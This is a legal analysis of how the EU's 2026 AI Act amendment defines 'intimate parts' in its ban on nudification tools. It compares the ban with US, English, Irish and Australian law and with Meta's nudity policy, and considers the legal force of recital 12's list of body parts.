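On 23 April 2026 Politico published an article headlined "Intimate talks: Brussels ponders the naked body in AI bill". It described a European Commission draft that listed the body parts that would count as intimate under the ban: the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, fully exposed buttocks, and female nipples or areolae (the darker skin around the nipple). The Commission left it to the negotiators to decide whether to add breasts.

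The negotiators had to decide whether to add the rest of the breast to the list of intimate parts, which already included female nipples. An ordinary topless picture would have fallen under the ban either way. Without the addition, a company could offer a tool that showed a stranger's bare breasts, as long as something hid the nipples.

### What is known about the talks

Neither side's March position named any body parts, so negotiators probably introduced the list in the four weeks between Parliament's final vote on its position and Politico's article.

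Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reported that a negotiating document dated 15 April already contained a number of agreements, mainly on technical details. On 23 April, *Intimate talks* (2026), on the news aggregator page onpagenews, described diplomats in Brussels as still debating the meaning of "intimate parts". The next political trilogue was five days away, according to a timeline on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

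There appears to be no public record of which governments or MEPs wanted breasts on the list, which did not, or what reasons they gave. The Commission's reason for leaving the point open is also unknown.

Governments' views on the ban as a whole are better documented. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (General Secretariat of the Council, 2026) compiles the written comments that 21 member states made in February on an earlier Council draft. The comments show that Spain had proposed the ban within the Council. Belgium supported the ban's aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Slovenia also supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed adding any prohibited practices because that could push the adoption of the whole package closer to August.

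Ireland's comment is the most relevant to the April dispute over breasts. Ireland backed a ban but asked for "careful and appropriate drafting" to avoid unintended consequences. That concern could lead a government to want either a precise list of body parts or a short one, so the comment doesn't show where Ireland stood on breasts.

"Dispute" may be too strong a word. An open point in the draft shows that the negotiators had not yet decided, but they may not have been far apart. The talks stalled on 29 April over a different issue, according to Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment*. Parliament's centre-right majority and Germany wanted to exempt products such as toys, boats and medical devices from the AI Act where other EU laws already covered them. Centre-left MEPs and several member states feared that this would weaken safety. Eight days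 later the negotiators agreed on the whole package, and the text that Agence Europe saw included exposed female breasts in its definition of intimate parts.

### A list or an open term

The negotiators could have kept "intimate parts" as an open term without a list, as both March drafts did, and left regulators and courts to interpret it.

The first argument for a list is that a company facing such large fines should be able to find out in advance what it must not do. EU lawmakers accept in recital 15 of the final text that some penalties for breaching the ban may be criminal in nature. This strengthens the argument, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and courts expect the law to define offences clearly.

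A list is also easier to build into software. To make a filter that blocks certain images, a company typically trains a model on pictures that people have sorted by hand. These people will nearly always agree on whether a nipple is visible, but they will often disagree on whether a picture shows something intimate. The filter will then be unreliable on the pictures where the company most needs it to work.

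Regulators would have the same problem when they test a tool. Suppose an authority types 500 requests into a chatbot and two officials separately count the forbidden pictures in the results. If they are looking for specific body parts, their totals should be close. With an open term, one official might count a woman in wet underwear and the other might not. Different ideas of what "sexualised" meant were probably one reason the January counts of Grok's images differed.

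Anyone who wants to sell sexual pictures of strangers can read a list and design a product that avoids only what it names. Grok's switch from bikinis to leotards after X tightened its rules is a mild example, though it may have been unintentional.

An open term is harder to evade in this way. EU courts regularly interpret laws by their purpose, and the purpose of this ban is to protect people's dignity and private life. If a picture showed bare breasts with a small sticker over each nipple, a court could therefore decide that the stickers make no difference. An open term can also cover a kind of picture that nobody had thought of in April 2026.

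It also would not have been unusual in Article 5, which already bans AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, under certain conditions. The Commission explains such terms in guidelines. It could have covered stickers and see-through fabric there, and revised the guidelines as the tools changed, without asking Parliament and the Council for a new law.

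But guidelines don't bind the courts, and a case about stickers might take years to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Until then, companies would have to run their filters without knowing how it would rule.

Whether the law lists body parts or uses an open term matters mainly for general chatbots, whose makers need to know where to set their filters, and for services that would redesign their products to stay just inside the law. It hardly matters for typical undressing websites, because they produce full nudity.

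A middle option is to list body parts as examples. Companies then know that the named parts count, and a regulator can still argue that something very similar should count too. The final text does this by introducing its list with the word "notably". This gives companies less certainty than a closed list would, but only for unusual pictures.

On balance, a list seems the better choice for this ban, because compliance and enforcement depend on people sorting large numbers of pictures consistently. A list is still weak at its boundaries, but how much that matters depends on where they are. A boundary does little harm if few victims would mind the pictures just outside it. This is why the question of breasts was worth arguing about, even though nipples were already on the list.

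### A nipple rule and a breast rule

The Commission's draft left open two possible rules. Under a nipple rule, a picture of a woman's chest counts as showing "intimate parts" only if a nipple or areola is visible. Under a breast rule, it also counts if it shows an exposed breast with no nipple in view.

The comparison below is an analysis of the wording, and no negotiator is known to have endorsed it. It assumes that each picture realistically shows an identifiable adult woman who has not consented, and shows no sexual activity and no other part on the list.

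| What the picture shows | Nipple rule | Breast rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bare breast, nipple under a sticker or a hand | Outside the ban | Inside |
| Bare breast, nipple blurred | Outside if the blur hides the nipple and areola completely, otherwise arguable | Inside |
| Bare breast from the side, nipple out of view | Outside | Probably inside |
| Breast under sheer fabric, nipple visible | Probably inside | Probably inside |
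| Breast under sheer fabric, nipple not visible | Outside | Unclear |
| Low neckline | Outside | Outside on any sensible reading |

The two rules differ most when the nipple is covered or blurred. Under the nipple rule, a coin-sized sticker would take a picture out of the ban, although the woman in it would look just as undressed to her colleagues or classmates and would probably feel little better about it. The breast rule would keep the picture within the ban because the breast is still bare.

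Blurring complicates the question because a tool may first create a sharp nude picture and then blur part of it. The provider would say that its system produces only the blurred version, which is all the user gets. A regulator could reply that the system had already generated a nipple, and that the ban applies to generating the material as well as showing it. The provider's argument would fail if it charged users to remove the blur, since they would then get the sharp picture.

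Even under a nipple rule, a company would find it risky to sell a tool that covered nipples with stickers, because image generators sometimes misplace small objects. If a service made 10,000 such pictures a day and the sticker slipped in one out of every 50, 200 pictures a day would show a nipple or areola. This would be foreseeable and repeatable, so the provider would need reasonable safeguards against it. But a careful company could add a second filter to discard the failures, and its product would then undress women almost completely and still be lawful under Article 5.

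Suppose a tool turns a holiday photo into a picture of the same woman in profile, naked to the waist, with her upper arm hiding the nipple. The nipple rule wouldn't apply. A regulator would have a strong case under the breast rule, because most of the breast is visible and only her own arm covers the rest.

Now suppose she is wearing a dress with very deep armholes that show the curve of the breast from the side. Part of the breast is bare here too, but people wear such dresses in public, and few would call the breast exposed. The breast rule has no exact point at which a partly bare breast counts as exposed.

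The Commission's draft dealt with a similar problem for buttocks by requiring them to be "fully" exposed. The negotiators could have used the same word for breasts. That would have kept the dress outside the ban, but it might also have excluded the woman in profile, since her arm hides part of the breast. The regulation's adopted list uses "exposed" without "fully" for both buttocks and breasts.

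The nipple rule handles sheer fabric fairly well. The April list, as reported, applied "fully exposed" to the buttocks but not to the nipples, so a nipple plainly visible through a thin blouse would naturally count. The breast rule adds little, because fabric thin enough to show a breast clearly will usually show the nipple too.

If it doesn't, the answer under the breast rule depends on what "exposed" means. A provider would say that a breast under fabric is covered, while a regulator would say that a breast is exposed if anyone can see it, even through fabric. Both readings are reasonable. This matters in practice because people had asked Grok for transparent clothes in January, and a tool that blocks requests to remove a woman's shirt may still allow requests to make it thinner.

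Neither rule should apply to a picture of a woman in a low-cut evening dress. This is obvious under the nipple rule, but the breast rule takes a little interpretation, since the upper part of the breast is bare and could be called exposed on a literal reading. That reading would probably go further than the governments wanted. While the Council was still working on its text, Digital Watch's *EU explores AI image generation safeguards* reported early signs that the ban might not apply to people in standard clothing such as swimwear. A swimsuit often shows as much of the breast as an evening dress does.

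The breast rule is still difficult for companies to apply to low necklines. A breast can be exposed to any degree, whereas a nipple is either visible or not, apart from a few blurred or see-through cases. A provider therefore has to choose a threshold for its filter, and will probably choose a cautious one that may block some harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a bridesmaid's dress in a wedding photo.

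Both rules also require someone to decide whether a chest is female, because the draft listed only female nipples and neither rule would have made a picture of a shirtless man unlawful. A filter has to classify chests by appearance and will sometimes get it wrong, for example with transgender people. The nipple rule makes this slightly harder because men's and women's nipples can look much alike, so the filter has to rely on the rest of the body.

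Nobody has published a count of pictures that show a bare breast but no nipple, so the number of images the choice affected in April is unknown. It was probably small, because both rules cover the undressing websites' usual output and neither covers Grok's bikini pictures. The choice mattered more for the products that companies might build once the ban applied. A nipple rule would have allowed tools that undress a woman without her consent as long as stickers covered her nipples, and it is hard to think of a legitimate business that needs to do that. The breast rule bans such tools, which seems to justify some uncertainty about necklines and side views.

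## How do other laws and platform rules draw the line?

Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women used the phrase "intimate parts" before anyone proposed to ban nudification tools. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write their own laws.

### The EU directive on violence against women

Article 5 of the EU's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) requires member states to make it a crime to publish images, videos or similar material showing a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. They must also criminalise producing or altering material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then publishing it. In both cases the conduct must be likely to cause the person serious harm. Threatening to do either to coerce someone must also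 be a crime.

The directive doesn't define "intimate parts". Article 2 defines eight terms, including "child" and "dependant", but not this one. Recitals 19 and 20 use the term without naming any body parts. The directive therefore offered negotiators no guidance on whether the term covers breasts.

The directive is also narrower for fakes than for real pictures, because its rule on manipulated material covers only sexually explicit activities. A fake picture of a woman having sex clearly falls under that rule. If the picture shows her standing naked, which is what undressing apps usually produce, a prosecutor would have to use the rule on intimate parts and argue that an invented body shows the intimate parts "of a person". The defence would reply that the parts belong to nobody, and Recital 19 doesn't settle the point. EU law is therefore now clearer about the company that offers an undressing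 tool than about the person who posts the result.

To commit this offence, a person must both make a fake and make it accessible to the public, which under Recital 18 means potentially reaching a number of people. A boy who nudifies a classmate's photo and keeps it on his phone would not commit the offence, but he probably would if he posted it in a large group chat.

Member states have until 14 June 2027 to bring their laws into line with the directive, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. The directive does not apply to Denmark. The other 26 states may adopt stricter rules, for example by criminalising fake nudes or listing body parts. It is less clear whether a state could leave breasts off its list, and the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to decide.

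### The United States

Several countries outside the EU, and one inside it, had already decided whether breasts count as intimate parts. The U.S. definition is closest to the Commission's April draft. Under *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (15 U.S.C. § 6851), people can sue anyone who discloses an "intimate visual depiction" of them without consent. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000.

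Under the American rule, a picture qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple". This list leaves out the buttocks, which the Commission's draft included when fully exposed. The word "uncovered" makes the American rule weaker on see-through clothing, because a defendant can argue that a nipple under sheer fabric is covered.

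The definition also includes pictures of sexual conduct and of sexual fluids on a person's body, so a fake showing semen on the face of a fully dressed woman would count. A definition that only listed body parts would not cover such a picture, though the Center for Countering Digital Hate included similar ones in its count of Grok's images.

The U.S. Take It Down Act of 2025 uses the same concept and makes it a crime to publish such pictures without consent. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a type of intimate visual depiction, so the nipple rule also applies to AI fakes.

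### England and Wales

The law of England and Wales is much broader. Under section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since January 2024, a photo shows someone in an "intimate state" if it shows all or part of their exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, or if it shows them doing something sexual or using the toilet.

The Act defines "exposed" broadly. A breast is exposed if it is visible through wet or transparent clothing, or if only underwear covers it. It is also exposed if something other than clothing, such as an object, a hand or a digital blur, hides an area no larger than underwear would typically cover. This definition settles most of the cases where a rule about nipples and a rule about breasts would give different results, including the sticker and the woman in profile with her arm across her chest.

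A definition this broad could cover ordinary clothes, so the Act excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding. That rules out a low-cut evening dress and probably an ordinary bikini, which would exclude many of the pictures that Grok made in January. But a picture of a woman in a bra and briefs would count, even if it showed no more skin than a picture of her in a bikini. This distinction seems to make more sense as a rule about privacy than as a measure of nudity, because many women who wear a bikini on the beach would not want strangers to see them in their underwear.

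These rules already made it an offence to share a fake without consent, because they also cover pictures that only appear to show someone in an intimate state. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, it has also been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to request one. The request is an offence even if nobody makes the picture, so a man who replied to a woman's post on X by asking Grok to put her in a transparent bikini would probably commit the offence even if Grok refused. The Act excludes edits that reveal nothing new, such as brightening an existing underwear photo.

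Britain also banned the tools. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traces the measure to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and an amendment by Baroness Bertin. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for generating fake intimate images. The offence took effect on 29 June, five months before the EU ban applied, and carries up to three years in prison. Managers who consent to or connive in their company's offence are also liable.

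The British ban on tools uses the section 66D definition, so it can cover an app that only strips women to their underwear. Neither a nipple rule nor a breast rule would cover that app unless its pictures also showed another listed part. The British position is less certain for general chatbots. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the company supplied the tool for generating such images, and a company could argue that it supplied a general-purpose assistant. If a court disagreed, the company could still defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making these images without consent.

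Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will apply section 66D to new offences, such as taking an intimate photo without consent, but will leave that section's list of body parts unchanged. It will also create a separate offence of sharing a picture of someone with semen on it. These changes had not taken effect as of July 2026.

### Ireland and Australia

Ireland's *Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020* defines an intimate image as one of a person's genitals, buttocks or anal region "and, in the case of a female, her breasts". The definition also includes images of underwear covering any of these parts and images of someone nude or engaged in sexual activity.

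A nudity category is useful because it doesn't depend on which body parts are visible. If a tool undresses a woman completely but a towel in the foreground hides her breasts and hips, the picture still shows her nude. The EU ban has no such category. The Irish definition also covers what "purports to be" a person's body, and an answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023) confirms that this includes deepfakes.

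Unlike the English definition, the Irish one has no rule for partly covered breasts and no exception for what people ordinarily show in public. A court would have to decide whether a picture of a woman in a low-cut top counts as a picture of her breasts. It would probably decide that it doesn't, but the Irish wording leaves more room for argument than the English.

Australia's definition, in section 15 of the *Online Safety Act 2021*, covers the genital and anal areas, whether bare or under underwear, and the breasts of anyone who is female, transgender or intersex. A picture also counts if it shows someone in a state of undress, in the shower or on the toilet. This wording has not changed since the original Act. As of July 2026, the latest version on the Federal Register of Legislation was a compilation from December 2024.

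In each case the picture must show the person in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. This condition suits a hidden-camera photo better than an AI fake. Suppose a tool undresses a woman in a photo taken on a busy street and keeps the street in the background. The person who posted the fake could argue that it isn't intimate because nobody expects privacy on a busy street. A court could answer that anyone would expect privacy while naked, wherever the picture places them. That seems the better reading, since the Act also applies to altered material.

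In September 2025, Australia's Federal Court considered a video that showed several people's genital areas and breasts during a sexual act without their consent, according to The Spectator Australia. Such a case is easier than the one on the street because people do not normally have sex in public.

Of the four countries, only Australia covers religious or cultural dress in its definition. If a woman always wears a hijab in public because of her religion, a picture of her without it can be an intimate image, again subject to the privacy condition. AI Forensics raised the same kind of case during the Grok scandal.

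This rule suits Australia's system because the person in the picture can complain to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, according to the original text in the Federal Register of Legislation. A woman can tell the regulator that she always covers her hair, but an image tool has only her photo, which doesn't show what she wears on other days. The tool's provider could block every request to remove a headscarf, but that would also stop women from making this edit to pictures of themselves.

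### The four definitions compared

| | Nipples | Whole breasts | Buttocks | Underwear | Religious or cultural dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Female, if uncovered | No | No | No | No |
| England and Wales | Yes, as part of the breast | Yes, with no mention of sex | Yes | Yes, where it alone covers the genitals, buttocks or breasts | No |
| Ireland | Female, as part of the breast | Female | Yes | Yes, over the genitals, buttocks, anal region or female breasts | No |
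| Australia | As part of the breast | Female, transgender or intersex people | Not named, but "a state of undress" may cover them | Yes, over the genital or anal area; less clear for breasts | Yes, if the person always wears it in public |

The English exception for what people ordinarily see in public and the Australian privacy condition limit these entries.

Three of the four countries include the whole breast, as the EU negotiators eventually chose to do. This is weak evidence of an international consensus, because all four are English-speaking countries with related legal traditions. But it shows that a breast rule was workable enough for other legislatures to adopt, and that the EU had alternatives to the American nipple rule.

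Underwear is a bigger difference between these laws and the April draft. England, Ireland and Australia all treat at least some underwear pictures as intimate, while the draft listed only body parts. The negotiators had some reason to be more cautious, because a provider's filter has to distinguish a bikini from a bra within seconds, often for a customer with a harmless purpose. A criminal court considers one picture at a time, usually after someone has complained, and can hear evidence about the circumstances. But the British government now applies an underwear rule to tools as well, so it evidently thought companies could comply.

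### Why most lists name only female breasts

The American and Irish definitions and the Commission's April draft mention only female nipples or breasts, most likely because of custom. Men go shirtless on beaches and sports fields, and a law that treated every male chest as intimate would cover many ordinary holiday photos. Women and girls are also the main victims of this abuse, according to the directive's recitals.

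A rule about nipples almost has to specify "female", because men have nipples too, but a rule about breasts can leave the word out. The English Act refers to "breasts" without adding "female", and few people would call an average man's chest "breasts". Even if the term did cover a shirtless man, the exception for things ordinarily seen in public would usually apply.

That exception makes the law depend on custom again. A judge deciding what people ordinarily see in public would probably treat a man's bare chest differently from a woman's. The answer could also vary from place to place, since women sunbathe topless on some European beaches but not on others. That variation would be a bigger problem for an EU law covering 27 countries than for a law covering England and Wales.

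Men usually lose little protection when a definition covers women's breasts but not men's chests. A full-frontal nude of a man counts under all four definitions because it shows his genitals. A fake picture of a shirtless man generally does not count, although it could still humiliate a teacher whose pupils pass it around, or a man who never shows his chest because of his religion or scars.

The consequences are more serious for transgender and non-binary people. Suppose an undressing app adds a woman's bare breasts to a photo of a trans man. In Ireland breasts count "in the case of a female", so a court might have to decide whether the law regards him as female before it could decide whether the picture was intimate. The American text refers to a "female nipple", which can describe what the picture shows whatever the person's sex. He would have a better claim under that wording, and the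 Commission's April draft used similar wording.

An early draft of Australia's Online Safety Act counted the breasts of transgender and intersex people as intimate only if they identified as female. *Submission on the Bill for a New Online Safety Act*, from the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab at the University of Western Australia, argued that a court would probably look at the person's actual identity rather than how they appeared in the picture. If so, an old topless photo might stop counting as intimate when the person in it no longer identified as female. Someone could also deliberately target a non-binary person, knowing that the rule did not protect them.

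The final Act dropped the words "identifying as female", so it now protects trans men. It still requires the person to be female, transgender or intersex. Many non-binary people describe themselves as transgender, but for those who don't, it is unclear whether the Act covers their breasts. The broader category of people in a state of undress may protect them, though the lab doubted that a court would read it so widely that the separate rule on breasts became redundant.

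### Meta's nudity rule

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long enforced a rule about nipples. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) examined how that rule works in practice. The board reviews Meta's decisions about posts and can overturn them, but Meta decides whether to follow its broader recommendations.

The case concerned two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The couple were raising money for one partner's top surgery, an operation that creates a flatter chest. In the first picture both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the second, one of them was bare-chested and covered their nipples with their hands.

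Meta's systems and several users flagged the posts repeatedly. Moderators judged each post acceptable more than once before another moderator removed it under a rule against soliciting sex, apparently because the posts combined breasts with a link to a fundraising page. When the board took up the case, Meta admitted it had made a mistake and restored both posts.

Meta also told the board that it would have allowed the pictures even with uncovered nipples, because the captions and hashtags made the transgender or non-binary context clear. So a moderator applying the rule correctly would have to read the text as well as look at the chest. The board found that the rule relied on a binary view of gender and forced moderators to make quick, subjective judgements about people's sex. Meta's internal guidance listed at least 18 additional factors for nipples and the exceptions, and moderators sometimes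 had to assess surgical scars.

The board recommended that Meta study the effects on human rights and then write clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender. It also asked Meta to check whether its nudity policy protected people from having their pictures shared without consent.

Meta agreed only in part. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, updated in June 2023, Meta promised an internal review that might lead to changes. It said it had already updated the policy more than 13 times in five years. It also argued that allowing all nudity would make it easier to share intimate pictures without consent, and that women and non-binary people might suffer most.

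Meta has kept the basic distinction. The March 2026 version of its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy still prohibits visible female nipples, with exceptions such as breastfeeding and protest. The policy also covers AI-generated images, whether or not they look like photographs.

Meta's argument about consent has some force, because a moderator usually cannot tell whether the woman in a topless picture agreed to its publication. A general rule against nipples therefore removes some abusive pictures that a consent rule would miss. But it also removes pictures that people chose to post of themselves, and it treats women and men differently.

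In Meta's rule, the word "female" restricts what women and some transgender people can show. The EU ban also names only female breasts, but because it depends on consent, the word determines who is protected from topless pictures made without their agreement. A woman can still let an AI tool create a topless picture of her, while a non-binary person who has not agreed to one may be unsure whether the ban covers it.

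In practice the two effects can occur together. A company that can't reliably check consent may block every picture that looks like a woman's bare chest. The tool could then refuse a trans man who wanted to edit a photo of his own chest before surgery. If a breast rule dropped the word "female", the filter would have to detect only whether the picture shows breasts, not the person's sex, but the problem of checking consent would remain.

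## What did the final law say, and how binding is its list?

According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, the trilogue of 28 April 2026 collapsed after about twelve hours over a dispute about products that other EU laws already cover, not over the ban on nudification tools. Parliament had made the ban a red line, so a deal without it was unlikely by then.

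The negotiators met on Wednesday 6 May and reached a provisional agreement early on 7 May, ahead of their fallback date of 13 May. They exempted only machinery from most of the AI Act, although Parliament had wanted to move twelve product laws out of the Act's direct scope, according to Agence Europe.

The deal looks like a mixture of Parliament's and the Council's versions, although Dell'Omodarme wrote that day that it took over Parliament's ban in full. The strict conditions for consent, the inclusion of audio, the separate ban on child sexual abuse material and much of recital 12 came from the Council.

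Parliament approved the text on 16 June. Its summary of the March position mentioned systems that "undress" a person, but its summary of the approved text does not. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban has applied since 2 December, so companies had just over four months to change their products.

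### The list and the April draft

The binding rule, Article 5(1)(ba), covers realistic material "of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" but names no body parts. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text sets out when the ban applies in more detail than either side's March position. That detail concerns what providers and deployers do, and the negotiators added nothing about the body to the article.

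The AI Act's definitions are in Article 3, and the negotiators added some new ones there. The signed law includes a binding definition of "small mid-cap enterprise" but not of "intimate parts".

Recital 12 lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, and "exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae". This list differs in up to three places from the Commission draft that Politico reported in April.

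| Body part | April draft | Recital 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Genitals | Listed | Listed |
| Pubic area | Listed | Listed |
| Anus | Listed | Listed |
| Buttocks | Only if "fully exposed" | If "exposed" |
| Female breasts | Left open | If "exposed" |
| Female nipples or areolae | Listed | Listed, probably only if "exposed" |

Adding breasts to the list ended the April dispute. A company can no longer exempt a topless picture from the ban by covering each nipple with a sticker.

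The change to the wording on buttocks got less attention but may affect more pictures. Suppose a chatbot puts a woman in a string bikini and shows her from behind. Under the April wording, its provider could have argued that her buttocks were not "fully" exposed because of the string. That argument is much weaker now that the word is gone. English law would probably exclude such a picture if people ordinarily wear that bikini in public, but recital 12 has no such exception. Some of the pictures that Grok made in January could fall under the ban if someone made them today, though nobody has counted how many showed people from behind.

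A court might still hesitate to treat ordinary beachwear as intimate. Early signs from the Council's talks suggested that the ban would not cover people in standard swimwear, so a judge could read "exposed" narrowly. But the negotiators had a narrower phrase available in April and did not keep it, which favours the broader reading.

The word "exposed" may also have narrowed the entry on nipples. In the April list, as reported, it did not apply to them. In recital 12, "exposed female" comes before "breasts, nipples or areolae", and both adjectives most naturally apply to all three nouns. If "female" applied only to breasts, a picture of a shirtless man would show an intimate part, which the negotiators can hardly have meant. If "female" also applies to nipples, "exposed" presumably does too. A nipple visible through a thin blouse would then count only if a nipple can be "exposed" while covered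 by fabric.

### What counts as "exposed"

The law does not define "exposed", but recital 12 states that the ban does not affect realistic, partly nude pictures "where intimate parts are not revealed". "Revealed" is broader than "exposed", because wet or sheer fabric reveals a breast even while covering it. A regulator could argue that the negotiators used the two words for the same idea, so a breast visible through a blouse is exposed.

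Article 5(1b), which is binding, supports the same reading. It exempts edits that do not "increase the exposure" of intimate parts already in a picture, such as brightening an existing nude photo. Because exposure can increase, the law seems to treat it as a matter of degree rather than a choice between covered and bare. A tool that makes a woman's shirt transparent increases the exposure of her breasts in the ordinary sense of the words.

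The provider would answer that Article 5(1b) only creates an exemption and does not define what the ban covers, and that a breast under a shirt is not "exposed" before or after the edit. I think the regulator has the better argument where the fabric hides almost nothing, because the victim is in practically the same position as if the tool had removed it. For a slightly translucent blouse, the provider would probably win.

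### What a recital can do

After the May deal, co-rapporteur Michael McNamara pointed out that the list "is in the preamble", the part of the law that contains the recitals. Dell'Omodarme took this to mean the list is not part of the legislative text itself.

Even so, the list has legal effects, because regulators and judges use recitals to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the recitals on an independent information site, notes this in its introduction.

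The EU's Court of Justice has limited the legal effect of recitals, which form part of a law's preamble. In Casa Fleischhandels (1989), it held that a recital may help explain a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In Nilsson (1998), it held that nobody can rely on the preamble to depart from a law's provisions. It added in Deutsches Milch-Kontor (2005) that a recital cannot justify reading a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

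The list of body parts stays within these limits. "Intimate parts" is a vague phrase that needs interpretation, and its everyday meaning easily includes bare breasts. A provider whose tool undressed women to the waist could argue that only a recital mentions breasts. That argument would probably fail, because the regulator would base its decision on Article 5 and cite recital 12 as evidence of what lawmakers meant by "intimate parts".

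Recital 12 also says that medical professionals may generate nude images of a patient who is incapable of consent, for instance in an emergency. But Article 5 requires the person's explicit consent and contains no medical exception. A hospital that relied on the recital would be asking a court to add an exception to the article, which the Court ruled out in Nilsson. A sympathetic court might find another way to protect doctors, but they have less protection here than recital 12 suggests.

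The negotiators could have avoided this by moving more of recital 12 into the article. They did so for edits that leave exposure unchanged, which appear in both places. The Council's March draft mentioned partly nude pictures in the article, but the final law mentions them only in the recital.

No one has published a reason for leaving the body parts in the preamble. One plausible explanation is that the Council's draft already explained its terms in recitals, so the list had an obvious place there. Negotiators may also find it easier to accept a sentence that does not bind on its own, especially when short of time.

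### Body parts that are not on the list

Recital 12 introduces its list with "notably", so other body parts could count too. But under the same sentence, the ban "should be limited to" realistic depictions of intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. A court could therefore recognise another intimate part but not extend the ban to nudity in general.

A court would probably ask whether an unlisted part is similar to the listed ones. It would also have to give effect to the qualifying words "female" and "exposed". If "notably" brought in men's chests, "female" would have no purpose, and if it brought in breasts under a thick sweater, "exposed" would have none. "Notably" therefore gives little support for extending the ban to shirtless men or ordinary underwear.

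It is more useful when the list doesn't fit a person's body well. Suppose a tool produces a realistic picture of a woman's bare chest after a double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts. The provider could say the picture shows no breasts, and perhaps no nipples. A regulator could answer that her chest is just as intimate as the parts on the list. The same argument could help a trans man if a tool gives him bare breasts and the provider claims they are not "female" because he is a man.

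Agence Europe quoted the recital in May as covering exposed female breasts, "including nipples or areolas", which treats nipples as merely part of the breast. The signed English text lists nipples separately, so a dress with a small hole that bares only a nipple would clearly count. The agency's article was translated from French, so "including" may be the translator's word, not the negotiators'.

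All 24 official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a company cannot just rely on the one that suits it best. Where versions differ, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose and general scheme. If one version of recital 12 suggested a closed list while the English one had "notably", a judge would have to choose a single meaning for the whole EU. The judge would probably favour the open list, because the purpose of the ban is to protect people from sexual abuse.

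### Is the list clear enough to justify a fine?

Recital 12 opens by stating that it is necessary "to define clearly the scope of the prohibition". Recital 14 describes the new bans as justified limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and as "closely tailored", proportionate and "prescribed by law". These are the lawmakers' own assessments, and a fined company could ask a court to check them.

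The company's best case would rest on the principle that a law must define offences and penalties clearly. EU courts apply this principle to heavy administrative fines as well as criminal cases, but they do not demand perfect precision. In AC-Treuhand (2015), a Swiss consultancy had helped other firms run a cartel but did not sell the products itself. It argued that EU competition law did not clearly cover such a firm. The Court of Justice upheld the fines. It accepted that judges may clarify a broad rule case by case if the result was reasonably foreseeable, and it expected professional firms to take legal advice when necessary.

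This reasoning gives the list more force than its place in the preamble suggests. A recital cannot create an offence, but it can make a court's reading of the article foreseeable. A provider whose tool produces images of bare breasts cannot credibly claim it had no warning, because its lawyers would have found "breasts" in the same document as the ban.

The list helps providers when an image shows only unlisted parts. A company that built its filter around recital 12 would be surprised by a fine for a picture showing none of the named parts. The word "notably" is some warning that the list is incomplete, but an engineer cannot learn from it what else to block. A court might therefore accept that an unlisted part is intimate and still be reluctant to uphold a large fine for a first violation. A regulator could avoid this problem by ordering the company to change its tool and fining it only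 if it refused.

The vagueness of "exposed" falls somewhere between these cases. Providers know that exposed breasts and buttocks count, so they know where the risk lies, but they cannot tell exactly how sheer a blouse or how narrow a bikini has to be to count. The AC-Treuhand judgment suggests that courts would expect them to leave some margin. A sensible regulator would bring its first case against an undressing service that produces full nudity.

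Moving the same list into Article 5 would have ended the argument about its legal status and left less room to dispute whether bare breasts count. It still would not have made clear whether a breast under wet fabric is "exposed", and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the meaning of that word.

### The Commission's guidelines

On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the new prohibitions apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The final version is therefore unlikely to appear until the ban has been in force for more than five weeks, and the draft that providers have in the meantime may still change.

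The Commission's existing guidelines on Article 5 are of little help in deciding which body parts count as intimate, because they came out more than a year before negotiators agreed on the ban. They date from 4 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator.

Guidelines are also non-binding, and when the European Commission published the 2025 set, it acknowledged that it is for the Court of Justice to interpret the law authoritatively. But guidelines can still restrict the Commission itself. In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), a competition case, the Court held that the Commission could not depart from its own published rules on fines without giving good reasons. If the same principle applies here, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could not easily fine a chatbot's provider for a kind of picture that the final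 guidelines treat as lawful.

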